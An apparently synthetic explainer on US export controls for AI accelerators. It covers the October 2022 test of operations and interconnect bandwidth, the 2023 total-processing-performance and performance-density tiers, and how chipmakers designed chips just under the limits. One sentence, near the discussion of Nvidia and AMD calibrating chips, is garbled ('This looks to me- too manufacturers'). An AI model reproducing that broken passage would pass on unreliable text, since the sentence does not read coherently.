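# Total Processing Performance and Performance Density in US Chip Export Controls

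## Chips, export licences and the quantities a rule can measure

The US government uses two measurements, total processing performance and performance density, to decide whether a company needs a licence to sell a computer chip to China. Total processing performance (TPP) measures how much arithmetic the chip can do at its theoretical best. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of silicon that does the arithmetic. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and administers the chip export rules, introduced both measures in October 2023. They replaced a test BIS had set a year earlier, which chipmakers had got round by designing products just below its limits.

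The rules target AI accelerators, chips that companies buy by the thousand to build and run AI models. BIS cannot easily monitor how a buyer in China uses them, so it restricts exports based on the chips' measured specifications. This works only to the extent that the specifications reflect what a chip is useful for, and a chipmaker that knows the limits can design chips to stay within them.

### What an AI chip does

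An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, arranged in tables. To process a question or a picture, a computer turns it into another table of numbers and multiplies the tables together. For each row of one table and each column of the other, it multiplies the entries pair by pair and adds up the products. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 tables this way takes a billion multiplications and about as many additions.

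Few of these sums depend on the result of another, so a chip with thousands of small multiply-and-add circuits can do thousands of them at once. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) describes this as the difference between AI chips and traditional processors. Many accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed for computer games, where drawing a scene takes similar arithmetic.

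Training sets a model's weights. The computer repeatedly runs examples through the model, measures the errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user. The two use the hardware differently, so a chip can be poor at one and good at the other.

A chip's advertised speed also depends on whether the calculation is dense or sparse. The chip carries out every multiplication in a dense calculation but skips entries that are zero in a sparse one. Some accelerators can skip half the multiplications if the zeros fall in a fixed pattern, which lets the manufacturer advertise twice the speed for the same chip.

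### Five quantities

Peak operations per second is the number of multiplications and additions a chip would complete if all its circuits worked on every clock cycle. By convention, one multiply-and-add counts as two operations. Accelerators reach hundreds or thousands of trillions of operations per second, hence the unit TOPS (trillions of operations per second). A manufacturer can calculate the peak from the chip's design without running any programs. Real programs run below the peak because the circuits spend part of their time waiting for data.

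Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. Eight bits can represent 256 different values, and sixteen bits can represent 65,536. Shorter numbers are less precise, but they need smaller circuits, and AI models still work well with them. A typical accelerator does about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. A TOPS figure therefore means little without the bit length, so BIS has multiplied the two together since 2022.

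Die area is the size, in square millimetres, of the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. A die can hold more circuits if it is bigger or if it comes from a more advanced factory. Performance per square millimetre is therefore a rough sign of how advanced a chip is, whatever its size. The largest single dies measure a little over 800 square millimetres, close to the most that chipmaking machines can print in one exposure. Designers get more area than this by joining several dies in one package.

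Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip moves data to and from its memory. A model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. When the model writes an answer for one user, the chip has to read all the weights for every word or part of a word. At two terabytes a second, this takes 35 milliseconds. The arithmetic, at two operations per weight, would take a 1,000-TOPS chip about 0.14 milliseconds. The arithmetic circuits are therefore idle nearly all the time, and doubling their number would make the answer almost no faster. Serving many users together keeps the circuits busier, because the chip can use each reading of the weights for all of them. Accelerators get their high bandwidth from high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory dies beside the processor.

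Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. The largest models do not fit on one chip, and developers train them on thousands. At each training step the chips have to combine their corrections to the model's weights, and slow links leave them idle. In 2022 BIS set a limit on this rate alongside its limit on arithmetic speed.

A manufacturer knows all five figures before it sells the first chip, and none of them depends on the customer.

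### How a chip comes to need a licence

BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Each entry has a code and a technical description. AI chips fall under 3A090. The 3 stands for electronics, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls*, and the A stands for physical goods as opposed to software or know-how. Since 2023, paragraph a of the entry has covered the more powerful tier of chips and paragraph b the less powerful tier. Exporters classify their own products by comparing them with the descriptions, and can ask BIS for a ruling if in doubt.

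Whether the sale of an item on the list needs a licence depends on where the item is going and on the reason for the control. An earlier edition of Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* estimated that $22.6 billion of American exports to China in 2020 were dual-use technologies on the list, and that BIS required licences for 2.1% of them. The requirement is much stricter for AI chips. In the interim final rule of 7 October 2022 (the October 2022 rule), the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) created 3A090 and required a licence for every chip in it bound for China, with a few narrow exceptions. In the October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) extended the requirement to several more groups of countries, partly because of reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries.

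The exporter next looks for a licence exception, a standing permission with conditions attached. In 2023 BIS created one that covers most of the weaker tier. A seller to China notifies BIS before exporting, and the government has 25 days to object. If no exception applies, the exporter applies for a licence, and BIS reviews the application under a published policy. Under a presumption of approval, BIS normally grants the licence. Under case-by-case review it weighs each application, and under a presumption of denial it refuses unless the applicant shows a strong reason to approve. Most applications to send 3A090 chips to China fell under a presumption of denial from the start. BIS expected the new chip controls to add 1,600 applications a year.

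BIS can still allow exports of chips above the limits by changing its licence review policy without changing the limits, as it did for some chips in January 2026.

Most advanced accelerators are made in Taiwan, beyond the reach of an ordinary American export law, so BIS controls them through a foreign direct product rule. Under the October 2022 version, a foreign-made chip that meets the 3A090 description falls under US regulations if the seller knows it is going to China and either specified American technology or software was used to make it or the factory's essential equipment is itself a product of such technology.

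These controls apply to an item whoever the buyer is. BIS also controls end uses. Under the October 2022 rule, an exporter needs a licence for a wide range of goods, including some far below the 3A090 limits, if it knows they will go into a supercomputer in China. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion operations a second) on 64-bit numbers within 41,600 cubic feet. BIS controls buyers through the Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence for goods other customers can buy freely. China's National University of Defense Technology has been on the list since 2015, because the US government believed that the university's supercomputers, which contained American processors, were used for nuclear weapons work. BIS can also inform a single company by letter that a particular sale needs a licence.

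Each of these alternatives has an obvious gap. An end-use control binds only a seller who knows, or has reason to know, what the goods are for. A list of buyers restricts only the buyers it names. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) recounts how Huawei, a Chinese electronics company and then the main target of the Entity List, sold its subsidiary Honor to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020. BIS did not list Honor, which resumed working with American suppliers.

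### Why BIS wanted a number

In the October 2022 rule, BIS justified the controls by saying that China was using advanced computing to speed up military planning and logistics, run autonomous systems for radar and electronic warfare, improve calculations for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and surveil its citizens. One public commenter objected that Chinese weapons mostly run on older chips made in China. BIS replied in 2023 that this may be true of certain weapons, but that the most advanced ones, and the supercomputers that help design them, need advanced chips.

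By then BIS was paying more attention to large AI models, which it expected to help with weapons design and battlefield decisions, and it wrote the October 2023 rule to cover chips useful for training them. Usefulness for training is not one of the five quantities, so any limit on those quantities is a proxy for it.

The case for controlling the chip rather than the customer rests on the difficulty of telling civilian from military buyers in China. Until 2020, according to the earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's report, BIS waived licences for many sensitive goods if they were for civilian use in China. This waiver depended on being able to identify civilian use. China's policy of military-civil fusion aims to remove the barriers between civilian research and industry and the armed forces, and BIS wrote in 2023 that the policy had made purely civilian transactions "much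 more challenging" for both the government and exporters to identify. A limit on the chip itself removes the need to identify them, but it also means that a Chinese hospital or game studio seeking a chip above the limit faces the same presumption of denial as a weapons laboratory.

BIS identifies controlled chips by numerical measures. A list of names would be out of date when the next product shipped, while a numerical description also covers chips that nobody has designed yet, including foreign ones. It also suits a system in which exporters classify their own goods, provided that two engineers calculate the same figure for the same chip. Companies complained that the October 2022 rule never defined an "operation", which they had to count, and that the industry had no agreed meaning for it. BIS accepted that the calculation was ambiguous, considered publishing a practitioner's guide, and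 in the end rewrote the entry with its technical advisory committee.

The clearer the number, though, the easier it is to design to. The Congressional Research Service's 2025 report describes Nvidia, the leading designer of AI accelerators, and its rival AMD as calibrating chips for China to fall just below the thresholds while remaining useful for AI development. This looks to me-

too manufacturers like an example to copy, and the Congressional Research Service names one: the Chinese memory maker ChangXin reportedly recalculated its chips' features to fall below the October 2022 limits.

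Fixed thresholds also become outdated, because a figure that marks out the most powerful chips one year can describe an ordinary product a few years later. BIS acknowledged in 2023 that it might have to re-evaluate its parameters over time. Limits on processing performance can also cover graphics cards made for gamers. BIS therefore exempted chips below a certain TPP that their makers neither design nor market for data centres, but this exemption depends on a judgement about the seller's intentions, which the numerical test was meant to avoid. The limits apply to each chip, so they do not restrict how many chips a customer buys.

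Once a limit is published, buyers know exactly what to stock up on before it takes effect. *Export Controls* (2024), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, reports that BIS issued its 2022 and 2023 rules as "interim final" rules, which could be enforced before the public comment period ended, partly to prevent stockpiling.

### The main rules, October 2022 to November 2026

- 7 October 2022: BIS released the October 2022 rule, with the first numerical limits on AI chips for China.
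- 25 October 2023: BIS published the October 2023 rule, which replaced those limits with TPP and performance density.
- 2 December 2024: BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory and added 140 companies to the Entity List, as Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, record.
- 15 January 2025: BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, and announced in May that it would not enforce it.
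- April 2025: The Trump administration halted sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip made to fit the limits, and reversed course three months later, according to Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.
- January 2026: BIS opened case-by-case review for Nvidia's more powerful H200 and similar chips, ABC News reports.
- 31 May 2026: BIS confirmed that sales to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a licence, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).
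- 19 November 2026: BIS began to require licences for chips bound for data centres that give Chinese companies remote use of more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

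## The October 2022 test of operations and chip-to-chip bandwidth

Six weeks before the October 2022 rule, the US government imposed a similar limit on two companies by letter. On 26 August 2022 it told Nvidia that, effective immediately, the company needed a licence to export its flagship A100 data-centre chip or the forthcoming H100 to China or Russia. Nvidia disclosed the order in a filing to investors, which Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* reproduces. The order also covered servers containing these chips. It extended to any future Nvidia chip that roughly equalled the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of its links to other chips, as SiliconANGLE (2022) reported from the same filing.

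AMD also received a letter and had to stop sending its top AI chip, the MI250, to China, but it could keep selling the older MI100, according to McGregor (2022), in *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales*. Nvidia estimated that it could lose up to $400 million in sales, while AMD expected no material effect. Nvidia also warned that the order could disrupt its work on the H100. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million*, the government then authorised that work and let Nvidia support American users of the A100 until 1 March 2023.

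The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022) identified the legal tool as an "is informed" letter, which BIS rarely used. BIS can send one when it sees an unacceptable risk that a product will reach a military user in China, Russia or a few other countries. TechCentral reported that the Commerce Department would not tell reporters what the new criteria were. Another chipmaker planning an accelerator in September 2022 therefore had no published figure to design around until the October 2022 rule set one for every chipmaker.

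### The wording of the test

In the original version of 3A090, BIS required a licence for China only if a chip met both of these conditions:

- its interconnect bandwidth was 600 gigabytes a second or more;
- its bit length multiplied by its TOPS came to 4,800 or more.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defined interconnect bandwidth as the "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate over all inputs and outputs". Exporters added the traffic in both directions, so a link carrying 25 gigabytes a second each way counted as 50. They did not count traffic to volatile memory, which loses its contents without power. Without this exclusion, an accelerator could have reached the threshold of 600 gigabytes a second through memory traffic alone, since the A100's memory bandwidth is between 1,555 and 2,039 gigabytes a second, depending on the version. The exclusion also meant that the rule did not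 limit memory bandwidth. BIS did count any rate that a chip was "programmable to have", so a maker could not avoid the control by shipping a fast link with a software setting that slowed it down.

Four sub-paragraphs set out how a chip could reach 4,800, because chips do arithmetic in different ways:

- **a.1** covered processors that execute instructions, such as GPUs. The exporter multiplied bit length by TOPS and added up the results for all the processors on the chip.
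- **a.2** covered circuits that calculate without executing instructions, which BIS called "primitive computational units". The exporter left out any unit that already contributed to the a.1 figure.
- **a.3** covered analog circuits and others that store more than two levels in one signal. Bit length has no obvious meaning for these, so the exporter multiplied their TOPS by 8.
- **a.4** covered mixtures. A chip with a score of 3,000 under a.1 and 2,000 under a.2 would have passed under either sub-paragraph alone, but a.4 added the two together.

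In a note, BIS listed the kinds of chip the test applied to, including GPUs, vision processors, programmable logic and chips built for a single customer's task. The test applied regardless of a chip's marketing name.

Five technical notes set the rules for the calculation. Two defined TOPS and the primitive computational unit. A third listed the operations that counted, which included integer and floating-point arithmetic and simple bit manipulation. A GPU can multiply two small matrices with a single instruction, and under this note the exporter counted every multiplication and addition that the instruction performed.

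Under Technical Note 4, the exporter took the speed the chip would reach with all its circuits running at once, which BIS assumed to be the highest figure the maker claimed in a manual or brochure. BIS made the same assumption about the transfer rate. If the chip could work in several number formats, the format with the highest product of bits and TOPS decided its status. Technical Note 5 limited the count to dense calculations, so the doubled speeds that makers advertise for sparse ones did not matter. If the maker had published sales literature, an official could therefore check the chip against it without testing the chip.

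### What multiplying by bit length does

A limit on TOPS alone would have needed to specify a number format, since the A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 4,992 trillion on single bits. If the limit had applied only to 16-bit operations, a designer could have avoided it by leaving out the 16-bit circuits and selling a chip that did the same work on 8-bit numbers.

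Multiplying by bit length deals with both problems. If a chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long, its score stays the same. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits reach the limit of 4,800, as do 300 trillion at 16 bits.

The A100 fits this scheme almost perfectly. In its description of the chip's design, NVIDIA (2020) gives these peak speeds for the tensor cores, the circuits that multiply tables of numbers:

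| Number format | Bit length | Dense peak (TOPS) | Bit length × TOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 1 | 4,992 | 4,992 |
| 4-bit integer | 4 | 1,248 | 4,992 |
| 8-bit integer | 8 | 624 | 4,992 |
| 16-bit floating point | 16 | 312 | 4,992 |
| TensorFloat-32 | 32 | 156 | 4,992 |
| 64-bit floating point | 64 | 19.5 | 1,248 |

Only the 64-bit format, which scientists use for physical simulations, gives a different product. On other chips the product varies more between formats, so the rule of taking the highest one mattered. Nvidia's previous data-centre chip, the V100, reaches 125 trillion operations a second at 16 bits but only 62 trillion at 8 bits. Its score is 2,000, based on the 16-bit figure, whereas the 8-bit figure would have given 496.

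### How closely the limits fit the A100

The A100 datasheet (NVIDIA, 2021) confirms the 16-bit figure of 312 and lists 600 gigabytes a second for NVLink, Nvidia's own connection between GPUs. The chip's score of 4,992 is 4% above the limit, and its NVLink bandwidth is exactly at the limit. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, since the August letter had already used the A100 as the standard for judging Nvidia's future chips. The V100, with a score of 2,000 and 300 gigabytes a second, was well below both limits, so in practice BIS drew the line between two generations of Nvidia's chips.

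The threshold was so close to the A100's score that a small reduction in the chip's performance would have put it below the limit. The A100 uses 108 of the 128 processor blocks on the full die, and each adds about 46 to the score. Switching off five more at the same clock speed would have lowered the score to about 4,761 and reduced the chip's arithmetic capacity by less than 5%.

Nvidia could have reduced the interconnect bandwidth just as easily. NVLink on the A100 has 12 links, each carrying 50 gigabytes a second counting both directions, so removing one leaves 550. That may not have been enough, because the datasheet also lists 64 gigabytes a second for PCIe, the standard connection between a GPU and the rest of a computer, and BIS's wording, "over all inputs and outputs", suggests adding the two. The A100's total would then be 664 gigabytes a second, or 614 after losing one link, which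 is still above the limit. Removing two links would have brought the total to 564, below the limit on any reading.

### Why one lower figure was enough

Because BIS joined the conditions with "and", 3A090 covered only chips that met both. A chip with ten times the A100's arithmetic throughput and 550 gigabytes a second of total interconnect bandwidth would have scored 49,920 but needed no licence under this entry. A chip with a score of 4,799 would also have needed no licence under it, however fast its links.

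Limiting a chip's bandwidth was a more attractive way to avoid the controls than limiting its score. A designer who chose to stay below 4,800 had to do so in every later generation, while foreign customers moved on to faster chips. Keeping chip-to-chip bandwidth below 600 GB/s instead allowed the designer to go on increasing the arithmetic indefinitely. Slower links hurt buyers who train large models, but don't affect a buyer who runs a model on a single chip. Nvidia chose slower links for the A800 and H800, the versions of its two restricted chips that it made for China.

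Chips with low enough processing performance faced no limit on chip-to-chip bandwidth, so makers could let them exchange data as fast as the technology allowed. A buyer could then make up for weaker chips by buying more of them. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security described buying a larger number of smaller chips as a workaround, and gave it as the reason for adding performance density to the replacement test.

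Fortune (2024) wrote that Nvidia and others had developed chips that complied with the 2022 limits and still offered "the same advanced capabilities". That is a slight overstatement, since a chip with slower links does lose some capability. But BIS found that some chips not covered by the 2022 limits could provide "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models, which is a serious weakness in a rule meant to restrict training.

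Requiring both figures to be high singled out chips suited to supercomputers and large training runs, the rule's stated aim, which is presumably why BIS wrote "and". Graphics cards for games do a great deal of arithmetic but are not built to be connected by the thousand, and network chips move a great deal of data without doing much arithmetic. An "or" at the same levels would have covered many ordinary products.

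The same rule contains an "or" test in 3A991.p, an entry for weaker chips. The entry covered chips with 8 TOPS or more, at any bit length, or with interconnect bandwidth of 150 gigabytes a second or more. It would have covered nearly any accelerator that 3A090 did not. But BIS controlled 3A991.p only on anti-terrorism grounds, so exporters needed a licence for destinations such as Iran, Syria and North Korea but not for sales to ordinary Chinese customers. BIS could use such a broad test there because it restricted so few sales. Under 3A090, which carried a presumption of denial for China, the same test would have cost American companies far more.

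### What the industry could not calculate

Exporters had questions from the start. At a public briefing on 13 October 2022, the day the rule was formally published, Kendler (2022), then the Commerce Department official in charge of export administration, mentioned more than 100 written questions. BIS issued its first answers on 28 October, covering Hong Kong and Macau, the definition of a chip factory, licences and encryption, among other subjects. The National Law Review's list of topics does not include how to calculate a chip's score.

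In January 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association (2023), whose members account for more than 99% of the American chip industry by revenue, complained that BIS had published the rule without any formal process for technical corrections. It argued that companies unable to understand a complex rule would either break it unknowingly or drop lawful sales to be safe, and that foreign manufacturers would redesign their products to avoid American parts. An association of exporters would be expected to object to export controls. BIS denied that only a handful of experts could follow the rule, and said it had consulted its technical advisory committees but had needed to act quickly.

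BIS received 43 relevant comments on the 2022 rule and sorted them into 78 topics, of which Topics 19 to 24 concern 3A090. In Topic 23, a commenter asked for a formula, and Topic 24 was the complaint that "operation" was undefined. BIS agreed with both comments on the calculation and said it would replace the measure with one based on objective criteria.

The technical notes support the commenters. For a primitive computational unit, BIS set the number of operations at 2N−1, where N is the number of inputs, including stored weights. One of its examples was the multiply-accumulate circuit, which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. This is usually counted as two operations, but 2N−1 is always odd. The formula gives three if N covers only the two numbers being multiplied, and five if it also covers the running total. GPUs largely avoided this problem because they fell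 under a.1, but a maker of more specialised chips could have reached very different scores for the same product.

The definition of bit length was also ambiguous, and this ambiguity did affect GPUs. BIS defined it as the highest bit length of any input or output of the operation. The A100's tensor cores can multiply 16-bit numbers and keep the running total in 32 bits. If the total counts as an output, the bit length is 32 and the A100 scores 9,984. BIS's example of 300 trillion operations "at 16 bits" suggests that it meant the length of the inputs. The A100 was above the limit either way, but a chip performing 200 trillion such operations a second would have been below the limit at 16 bits, with a score of 3,200, and above it at 32 bits, with 6,400.

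In Topic 20, a commenter pointed out that "bit-manipulation operations" could describe almost any data processing, and asked about components for routers and switches that happened to meet the limits. BIS answered that it had not intended to control telecommunications equipment or parts designed for it, and that it classified routers and switches in a different category from computers. This settled the matter for router makers because of their products' purpose, and BIS did not change the numerical limits.

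Topic 22 concerned field-programmable chips, which were harder to measure. Such a chip leaves the factory as a grid of uncommitted circuits, which the customer configures for a particular job. It has no inherent speed of calculation or communication until it is configured, and its theoretical maximum depends on the best configuration anyone could devise. The commenter suggested a practical manual, or borrowing measures from other entries on the control list. One of those entries uses the number of input and output connections, which is fixed when the chip is made. BIS instead simplified the formula for all chips.

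Topic 19 covered overlap with Adjusted Peak Performance, an older measure that BIS applied to computers. A commenter could not tell which limit governed a licence application for China. BIS replied that the older measure adds up performance across many chips while 3A090 applies to a single chip, and conceded that a machine could exceed both limits. BIS added a paragraph to the older entry to identify such machines.

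In Topic 21, a commenter asked BIS to explain how to calculate the transfer rate over all inputs and outputs. The A100's total is either 600 or 664, depending on the method. BIS replied that it "retains this parameter" in the revised 3A090 and had rewritten the technical notes for clarity. However, the new limits later in the same document use only total processing performance and performance density.

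## The October 2023 test of total processing performance and density

On 17 October 2023, BIS announced in the press release *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* that it was removing interconnect bandwidth from the test. The new text of 3A090 contains no transfer rate, despite BIS's reply to Topic 21. Perhaps whoever drafted the reply was thinking of 3A991.p, which kept its bandwidth limit. A chip's status under the new 3A090 depends on its TPP, its performance density and, in some cases, whether its maker designs or markets it for data centres.

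### Why BIS dropped the bandwidth limit

Nvidia had used the A800 and H800, which had slower links, to avoid the October 2022 rule. Patel, Xie and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Wafer Wars*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that the company had shipped hundreds of thousands of them to China. Both chips scored above 4,800, so BIS could control them simply by deleting the bandwidth condition. This change also extended the controls to chips from Intel and AMD.

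CSIS's *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, describes BIS as giving up interconnect speed in exchange for performance density. That is accurate, but the two changes addressed different problems. Deleting the bandwidth condition extended the controls to powerful chips with slow links, while adding density extended them to chips that were too weak to reach 4,800 on their own but that a buyer could combine. Without the bandwidth condition, BIS also needed another way to keep gaming cards out of 3A090, and it chose a test based on the chip's intended use.

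In the October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still considered limiting connections, and asked the public for technical ways to exempt chips that nobody could combine in large numbers. Its example was a product containing up to 256 accelerators, which could exchange data quickly with each other but could send or receive no more than 1 gigabyte a second outside the set. Each device would identify itself to the others with a cryptographic signature, using a key held in tamperproof hardware. A customer could then train small or medium models on the set but not the largest ones. The proposed cap for the whole set is one six-hundredth of the 2022 threshold for a single chip, which suggests how slow BIS now thought links would have to be to prevent large-scale training.

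### Calculating total processing performance

BIS defines TPP by a formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip.

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations a chip can perform, in trillions per second. BIS writes this operation as D = A × B + C, where C is the running total. The A100 can perform 156 trillion such operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16, or 4,992, the same as its score under the October 2022 rule. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the new measure "extremely similar" to the old one. The main difference is that BIS clarified several points that engineers could have interpreted differently.

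The factor of 2 follows the industry convention of counting a multiply-accumulate as two operations. Chipmakers' data sheets use the same convention, so an exporter can usually take 2 × MacTOPS directly from them. This convention replaces the ambiguous 2N−1 formula, and bit manipulation no longer counts.

Bit length is now the largest bit length of the two inputs to the multiplication, A and B, regardless of the lengths of the running total and the result. This settles the ambiguity that could have doubled the A100's score. For a chip that multiplies 4-bit weights by 16-bit data, the exporter uses 16 bits.

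Some readers still had trouble with this. Nvidia's RTX 4080, a gaming card, can do 320 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers while keeping the running total in 16 bits. Patel and colleagues mention a reading of the rule that would put the card over the limit. That reading presumably counts the operations as 16-bit, which gives a score of 5,120. Under BIS's definition, they are 8-bit operations and the score is 2,560.

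BIS kept three counting rules from 2022. The exporter uses the highest-scoring number format, counts only dense calculations, and takes the highest figure the maker claims in its manual or brochure. (The regulation reads "in annual or brochure", an apparent misprint that BIS repeated in 2024.) Publishing a lower figure gives the maker no legal advantage, because the definition still requires the theoretical maximum.

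Adding up the performance of a chip's processing units is less straightforward when the units are of different kinds. Suppose one unit scores 3,000 at 16 bits and 2,000 at 8 bits, and another works only at 8 bits and scores 1,900. Adding each unit's best score gives 4,900, which is above the limit of 4,800. Adding the scores separately for each format gives 3,000 at 16 bits and 3,900 at 8 bits, both below the limit. CSET's instructions are to calculate the performance for every bit length and then choose the highest value, which suggests 3,900 is the right figure, but BIS's technical notes would support either answer.

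The exporter must also decide what counts as one chip. According to CSET, the regulations define an integrated circuit broadly enough to include several separately packaged chips on one circuit board. CSET says exporters should calculate both measures at the highest level of integration, up to the whole board, so two chips with a TPP of 2,500 each would count as 5,000 if a maker sold them on one board. It adds that BIS had treated boards this way since 2022. A bare die can also have a higher TPP than the finished product, because makers often switch off parts of a die when they test and package it.

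The new entry covers chips with "digital processing units", and BIS deleted the sub-paragraph that had covered analog circuits. A purely analog accelerator therefore seems to fall outside 3A090. This matters little for now. Patel and colleagues expected China to invest in analog computing, among other alternatives, but thought none of them was promising for the kinds of model then in use.

### The area that counts towards density

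Performance density is TPP divided by what BIS calls the "applicable die area", which is the total area, in square millimetres, of all logic dies made with non-planar transistors. In a planar transistor the current flows through a flat channel in the surface of the silicon, while in a non-planar one the channel stands up from the surface, usually as a thin fin, so more transistors fit in the same space. CSET puts the dividing line at roughly the 16-nanometre generation of manufacturing, so practically every recent accelerator uses non-planar transistors.

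At a briefing on 6 November 2023, Kendler explained that exporters should count the entire logic die, including its caches (small, fast built-in memories), but not separate memory stacks beside the processor. BIS repeated in its FAQ that no high-bandwidth memory counts, because it is memory and not logic. If a maker stacks logic dies on top of one another, the exporter adds the areas of all the levels. Two stacked dies of 400 square millimetres each therefore count as 800 square millimetres, although they take up only 400 on the board.

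Excluding planar dies prevents a designer from halving a chip's density by attaching a large die of cheap, older silicon that does very little. It also means that a chip made entirely with planar transistors has a counted area of zero. Its density would be its TPP divided by zero, and the technical notes do not say how to treat it. This matters little in practice, because hardly any such chip would reach a TPP of 1,600.

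Density is harder to check than TPP because makers advertise speed, but many do not publish die areas. When CSET classified more than 100 chips under the new rule, it could not calculate the density of some because it could not find their areas. A distributor selling another company's chip may have the same problem. *Navigating the New Export Maze* (2024), a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that an exporter that does not know the density can authorise BIS to ask the designer.

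According to CSET, factories that make chips for other companies cannot work out TPP and performance density from a customer's design files and rely mainly on what the customer tells them. BIS therefore gave them a simpler warning sign, based on two features they can see for themselves. If a design will go into a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the factory has to look into whether it needs a licence.

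### The two tiers

BIS set these limits for the two paragraphs of 3A090. The last two columns give the consequence for a sale to China.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density | Data-centre chip | Other chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any | Licence | Notification |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence | Exempt if TPP is below 4,800 |
| b.1 | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Notification | Exempt |
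| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Notification | Exempt if TPP is below 4,800 |

As written, b.2 has no upper limit on TPP, so a chip with a TPP of 6,000 and a density of 4 meets both a.1 and b.2. Meeting b.2 does not help the chip's maker, because any data-centre chip that meets paragraph a is ineligible for the notification route.

CSET offers a plausible explanation for this structure. Officials probably wanted to lower the threshold from 4,800 to 1,600 to cover weaker data-centre chips that Chinese companies could buy in quantity. On its own, a limit of 1,600 would also have covered ordinary gaming cards and discontinued data-centre chips such as Nvidia's V100, a 2017 chip with a score of 2,000. Density separates these older chips from newer ones, which usually also need less energy per calculation. The data-centre criterion then excludes the gaming cards. BIS wrote that paragraph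 b covers chips that a "sufficiently well-resourced actor" could still use to train large AI systems.

BIS did not explain in its discussion of the new limits why it chose 5.92, but a chip with a TPP of 4,800 and a density of 5.92 has about 811 square millimetres of logic, close to the most that fits on one die. A single-die chip that reaches 4,800 will therefore nearly always exceed the density limit. The separate TPP limit matters mainly for packages of several dies, which can reach 4,800 without exceeding the density limit.

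### Which data-centre chips need neither a licence nor a notification

A designer decides how much arithmetic to put on a chip and how large to make it, so it helps to turn the density limits into areas. Dividing the TPP by each limit gives the areas at which a data-centre chip's treatment changes:

| TPP | Licence needed up to | Notification needed up to | Uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | Never | Never | At any area |
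| 1,600 | 270 mm² | 500 mm² | Above 500 mm² |
| Just under 2,400 | 405 mm² | 750 mm² | Above 750 mm² |
| 2,400 | 405 mm² | 1,500 mm² | Above 1,500 mm² |
| Just under 4,800 | 811 mm² | 3,000 mm² | Above 3,000 mm² |
| 4,800 or more | At any area | – | Never |

On a graph of TPP against density, the uncontrolled region looks like a staircase. Below a TPP of 1,600, there is no limit on density. From 1,600 to just under 2,400, the density must be below 3.2, and from 2,400 to just under 4,800, it must be below 1.6.

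A TPP just under 2,400 is the most attractive to a designer. A chip at that level needs more than about 750 square millimetres of counted silicon to keep its density below 3.2, which still fits on one very large die. At 2,400 the required area doubles to 1,500 square millimetres, so the maker would have to join at least two dies. A chip just under 4,800 would need four of the largest dies to do slightly less arithmetic than one A100, and few customers would pay for that. In practice, the most powerful data-centre chip that a company can sell to China without asking BIS has a little under half the TPP of an A100. Nvidia later designed the H20 to fit within these limits.

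### Small chips and extra silicon

If a designer cuts a chip into three equal parts, each part has a third of the TPP and a third of the area, so the density stays the same. The following chips are invented, and all are for data centres:

| Chip | TPP | Counted area | Density | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large chip | 4,950 | 750 mm² | 6.60 | Licence |
| One third of the large chip | 1,650 | 250 mm² | 6.60 | Licence |
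| The same third on a bigger die | 1,650 | 400 mm² | 4.13 | Notification |
| The same third on a still bigger die | 1,650 | 520 mm² | 3.17 | Uncontrolled |
| A slightly slower third | 1,590 | 250 mm² | 6.36 | Uncontrolled |
| Large chip with about half its circuits off | 2,390 | 750 mm² | 3.19 | Uncontrolled |

Under a limit of 4,800 on TPP alone, a customer could have bought three of the small chips, each with a TPP of 1,650, and had as much processing power as the large one. With the density limit, each small chip needs a licence too. Patel and colleagues were surprised that the new rule covered Nvidia's L4, a small data-centre card they thought was well below what even China hawks wanted to restrict.

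The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that density "prevents the workaround" of buying more small chips, but this is true only for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600. The slightly slower chip in the table loses less than 4% of its speed and is not controlled at all, although it is still very dense. Four of them have a higher combined TPP than the large chip. According to CSET's interpretation, the maker could not mount all four on one board, but it could sell them on separate boards with links as fast as engineers could make them. A buyer would still have the added cost and trouble of running more chips.

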